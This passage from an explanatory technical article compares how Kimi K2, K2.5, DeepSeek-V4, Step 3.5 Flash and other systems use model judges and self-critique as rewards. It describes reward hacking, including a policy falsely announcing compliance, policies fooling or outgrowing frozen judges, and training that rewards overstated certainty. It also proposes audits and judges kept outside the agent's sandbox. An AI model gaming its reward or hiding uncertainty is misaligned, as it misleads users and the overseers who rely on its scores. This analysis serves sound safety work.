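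For shaping to help, the trainer must also compute a separate advantage for each step from the rewards that follow. Ordinary GRPO gives each attempt one total, and all attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to every total and subtracting the mean removes it. Even with separate step advantages, if the trainer divides the step rewards by their own standard deviation, the weight can cancel out, as it did for Wang's agents.

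A simpler method is to credit each step with only its own bonus, not those of later steps. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains agents to find evidence in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), credits each turn with the outcome reward plus that turn's own rewards. This directly identifies which search was useful. But the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, because a step that raises the potential keeps its bonus even if the next step undoes the progress.

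### Kimi K2's self-critique

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* describes a large system in which the type of reward depends on the task. Programs score the tasks they can check, and K2 judges its own answers to creative-writing prompts and open-ended questions. K2 writes several answers to each prompt, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing them in pairs.

The critic uses three kinds of rubric. The core rubrics describe what Moonshot wants from an assistant in general:

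- An answer should be clear and relevant, with no unnecessary detail and a single choice when the user asks for one.
- It should keep a conversation flowing naturally and in a suitable tone.
- It should concentrate on the request, without flattering the user or commenting on the question itself.

The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and the other forbids explaining why the answer is good or how well it meets the request. The second targets the exploit seen in the Rubric-ARM experiment, where a policy learned to announce that it had followed the instructions. Finally, Moonshot's data team writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, K2 may weigh it against its own preferences.

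Moonshot first trained K2 to act as a critic by fine-tuning it on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with K2's latest attempts at tasks where programs can check which attempts are right. This was meant to help the critic keep up with the policy and base its more subjective judgments on what it had learned from objective results.

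The training objective differs from GRPO. For each prompt, K2 makes several attempts, and training minimises the average of

(r − mean − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

The mean is taken over the group's rewards, and τ controls how far the policy can move. At the start of an update, the new and old probabilities are equal and the logarithm is 0, so training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The square reaches zero when the logarithm equals (r − mean)/τ. For example, if an attempt's reward is 0.5 above the mean and τ is 0.5, training pushes its probability towards e (about 2.7) times the old value. Because the formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, answers that the critic rates almost equally have little effect on the policy.

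Moonshot added three things to this objective. Answers that exceed the length limit for their type of task get a penalty. An extra loss on hand-picked examples helps K2 retain what it learned earlier. K2's attempts are very random at first, so that it explores, and become less random as training continues.

K2's training supplements self-critique with other checks. One tests for false claims of compliance when K2 follows complex instructions. Another uses a separate model, trained to find factual claims that the context doesn't support, to supply a reward for faithfulness. These checks may contribute as much as K2's own critic to its reliability on open-ended work.

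In the appendix on rubrics, Moonshot warns that the system may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, because the rules penalise disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong" and the rubrics favour a single, decisive answer. As a result, K2 may overstate its certainty. The two prescriptive rules in the appendix don't mention hedging, so the critic may be applying them more broadly than their wording. Overstating certainty is a serious fault in a research agent. If the evidence on a drug is mixed, the critic could rank a report that says so below one that makes a clear recommendation, and training would then teach the agent to hide the disagreement.

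### Does judgment learned on checkable tasks carry over?

Moonshot's design relies on the assumption that a critic becomes better at judging essays by learning to judge mathematics and code. Some of the skills overlap. A critic that has learned to find a wrong sum in a proof may well find one in a travel budget. Training on many plausible but broken programs may also make it less likely to overrate writing because it is fluent.

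Other qualities, such as whether a story is moving or a question is worth asking, have no counterpart in checkable tasks, so a critic can't learn to judge them from test results. The critic could also learn clues that are reliable only on checkable tasks. In mathematics, an attempt that reaches one definite answer is more likely to be right than one that doesn't. If the critic applied the same clue to an open question, it would reward unjustified certainty, the bias that Moonshot warns about.

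*Kimi K2* doesn't isolate the effect of combining the two rewards. It evaluates only the finished model, which won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark graded by language models, and 54.5% on the hard prompts. In July 2025, the model also ranked fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. These good results also depend on K2's size, its data and the rest of its training. The gap between the two Arena-Hard scores doesn't isolate the effect either, since the scores come from different prompts.

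A blind comparison of two copies, like the one suggested earlier to test whether skills carry over, could isolate the effect of updating the critic. One copy would keep its critic fixed after fine-tuning, and the other would keep updating its critic on checkable tasks. People would also check how often each critic agreed with human rankings. If the answers improved but the agreement didn't, the benefit would probably come from something other than better judgment.

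### DeepSeek-V4 and Step 3.5 Flash

DeepSeek went further in the same direction with *DeepSeek-V4*, which grades its own work on hard-to-verify tasks. DeepSeek says a small but diverse set of human labels was enough. It also claims that the scores are highly robust, but this is hard to assess because the company gives no figures for the model's accuracy as a judge and doesn't specify what reward the model earns for judging.

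The self-judge's influence on the final model is also less direct than in K2. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists, each with prompts and rewards for its own field. It then merges more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempts and learns to match the specialists' word probabilities. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. Self-judged rewards in one field can't directly disturb the training of a specialist in another. But the student learns to imitate each specialist, including any habit that raises the judge's score without improving the work.

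The Chinese company StepFun also divides rewards by task but keeps the judge separate, according to its report *Step 3.5 Flash* (February 2026). Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following. A model checks answers in science and mathematics because this worked better than a program that matches mathematical expressions, by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps. The model probably did better because many correct answers can be written in more than one way.

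For open-ended answers, a judge model compares each attempt with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the attempt is better. StepFun converts this confidence into an expected win rate and uses that as the reward. Unlike a ranking within the group, this reward can show whether answers are improving overall, but it becomes less informative once the policy clearly surpasses the reference, because the win rate levels off. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the attempt's score lead over the reference, a lead of 1 gives a win rate of 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95% and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

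The judge lowers its confidence for long answers, and StepFun gives no reward to answers with made-up citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. This is nearly the opposite of the bias in K2's rubrics. A separate judge decides whether a research report satisfies each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The "partly" verdict often disagreed with experts' preferences, so StepFun converts the three verdicts into two reward levels.

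StepFun's general judge is not fully independent of the policy. It started as a copy of the company's fine-tuned model, so it probably shares many of the policy's blind spots. But it was then trained separately on preference data, and updates to the policy don't change it. During this training, another model checked the judge's reasoning and reduced its reward if it picked the right answer for a bad reason. Over 200 training steps, adding this check improved results by 0.5–3% on every benchmark. This is evidence that a judge's reasoning matters, although the experiment didn't compare a separate judge with a self-judge.

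### From K2 to K2.5

Moonshot's next major version uses model judges more widely. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), rule-based rewards still score reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable results, but model judges now supplement them for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things such as documents. The judges give fine-grained scores for qualities such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and the appearance of the finished work.

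The report gives no formula for combining the judge's score with the checker's result, so the score may count only when an attempt passes the check, or it may be added either way. The difference matters on hard tasks, where an added score would guide the policy even if every attempt failed. The training objective subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the objective itself would not cancel a small weight on the judge's score.

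Moonshot describes these judges as an extension of K2's self-critique but doesn't specify whether the policy in training acts as the judge. To prevent the policy from exploiting a single set of preferences, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task. This should help against tricks that score well under only one rubric, but less against a weakness in the judge that affects scores under all of them, such as a preference for confident prose.

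K2.5's training also controls an auxiliary reward in a way that other developers could adapt. To encourage shorter answers, Moonshot sets a length budget for each problem, based on the lengths of correct answers. In alternate phases of training, an answer that exceeds the budget earns nothing, but only if the model already solves that problem often enough. The budget doesn't apply to harder problems. In tests on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, this method reduced output by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance. A self-reward for style could follow the same rule and count only once the checker shows that the policy can do the task.

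### Rubric scores for software agents

The best evidence that a judge can add something to tests comes from the April 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, though it doesn't involve self-rewards or reinforcement learning. They collected attempts using their rubric-guided choice of steps, then fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model on them. The judge, another ByteDance model, weighted four criteria equally: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. It also had access to the correct fix. Each training set contained 500 attempts.

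In some versions, the judge instead chose between longer segments of work along with their results. The table shows how many of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks the agent solved after training:

| How the attempts were selected | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Tests and rubric, 3 options per step | 39.3% |
| Tests and rubric, 5 options per step | 42.6% |
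| Tests and rubric, 3 options per seven-step segment | 40.2% |
| Tests and rubric, 3 options per five-step segment | 40.5% |

With five options per step, the agent also made an avoidable error, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, on 27.8% of tasks, compared with 32.7% when only the tests were used to select the data. It needed 32.0 steps on average instead of 35.2.

The judge doesn't need to be a better programmer than the agent. In another experiment, the agent initially solved 48.0% of the tasks, while the judge could solve only 43%. Training on attempts that passed the tests left the agent at 46.8%, and adding the rubric raised it to 50.6%. But the judge was shown the correct fix, which makes judging much easier and isn't possible on most open-ended tasks.

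The smaller differences may be due to chance. With 500 tasks, the margin of error on each success rate is about four percentage points, and Huang and colleagues regard the drop from 48.0% to 46.8% as normal fluctuation. Generating five options at every step also takes much more computation, and the method that used only tests was apparently not given a matching increase in attempts.

Selecting training data is also a much less demanding test of a judge than reinforcement learning. The judge picked actions from a model that had never trained against it, so the model could not have learned what the judge wrongly accepts. Huang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Their results support gating, since the tests determined the final verdict on every attempt, but they don't show that the rubric would stay reliable over hundreds of updates.

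### Safeguards

A developer can test a self-judge by setting aside some tasks that a checker can grade. The policy attempts these tasks at regular intervals, and the self-judge grades the attempts without the checker's results. Neither grade goes into training. The most important measurement is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts, because over-reward tends to do more harm than under-reward. With 400 failed attempts and an acceptance rate around 20%, the estimate is accurate to about four percentage points. The jump from 65% to 91% in Zhou's experiment would have been obvious with far fewer failed attempts.

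The audit has to use a source of truth other than the judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains a model with a publicly available reward model and checks the score on a separate set of prompts every five steps. This can show whether the improvement extends to new prompts, but the same reward model scores both sets, so both scores will rise if the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in that model. The project also found that a judge's results on existing answers can be misleading. The reward model separated good answers from bad ones by the widest average margin on one dataset, yet it had trouble grading the policy's new answers to the same prompts consistently.

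Checkable tasks can't reveal every fault, because a judge may remain strict about arithmetic while becoming more lenient about essays. For open-ended work, people need to read some of the attempts. A random sample shows the average quality, and a sample of the highest-scoring attempts is the best place to find exploits. People can also compare answers from before and after a stretch of training without knowing which is which. With 100 pairs, 50 to 60 votes for the newer answers could easily be due to chance, so a small review can detect only fairly large changes.

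Limiting the length of training is a crude safeguard, but several results support it. DeepSeek used its preference rewards for R1 only in the last 400 steps, and intrinsic rewards often help at first but ruin the model later. In Wang's experiments, no change to the training rescued an ALFWorld agent once it had fully collapsed. However, a warning rule based on how much the extra reward varied within groups detected three new collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. A developer who saves the model frequently can therefore return to a version from before the decline. The right limit will differ between models and tasks, so it is better to decide when to stop from an audit than to fix the number of steps.

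The last safeguard is a judge that the policy cannot change. It should have its own weights, and its rubrics and code should be outside the agent's sandbox. StepFun's judge has separate weights, whereas in K2 and DeepSeek-V4 the same training changes both the model's judging and its answers. But a policy can still learn to fool a frozen judge or outgrow it, as Zhou's experiment and *J-Zero* showed. Developers will therefore need to update the judge periodically, using human labels or results from checkable tasks, and repeat the audit before the new version gives rewards.
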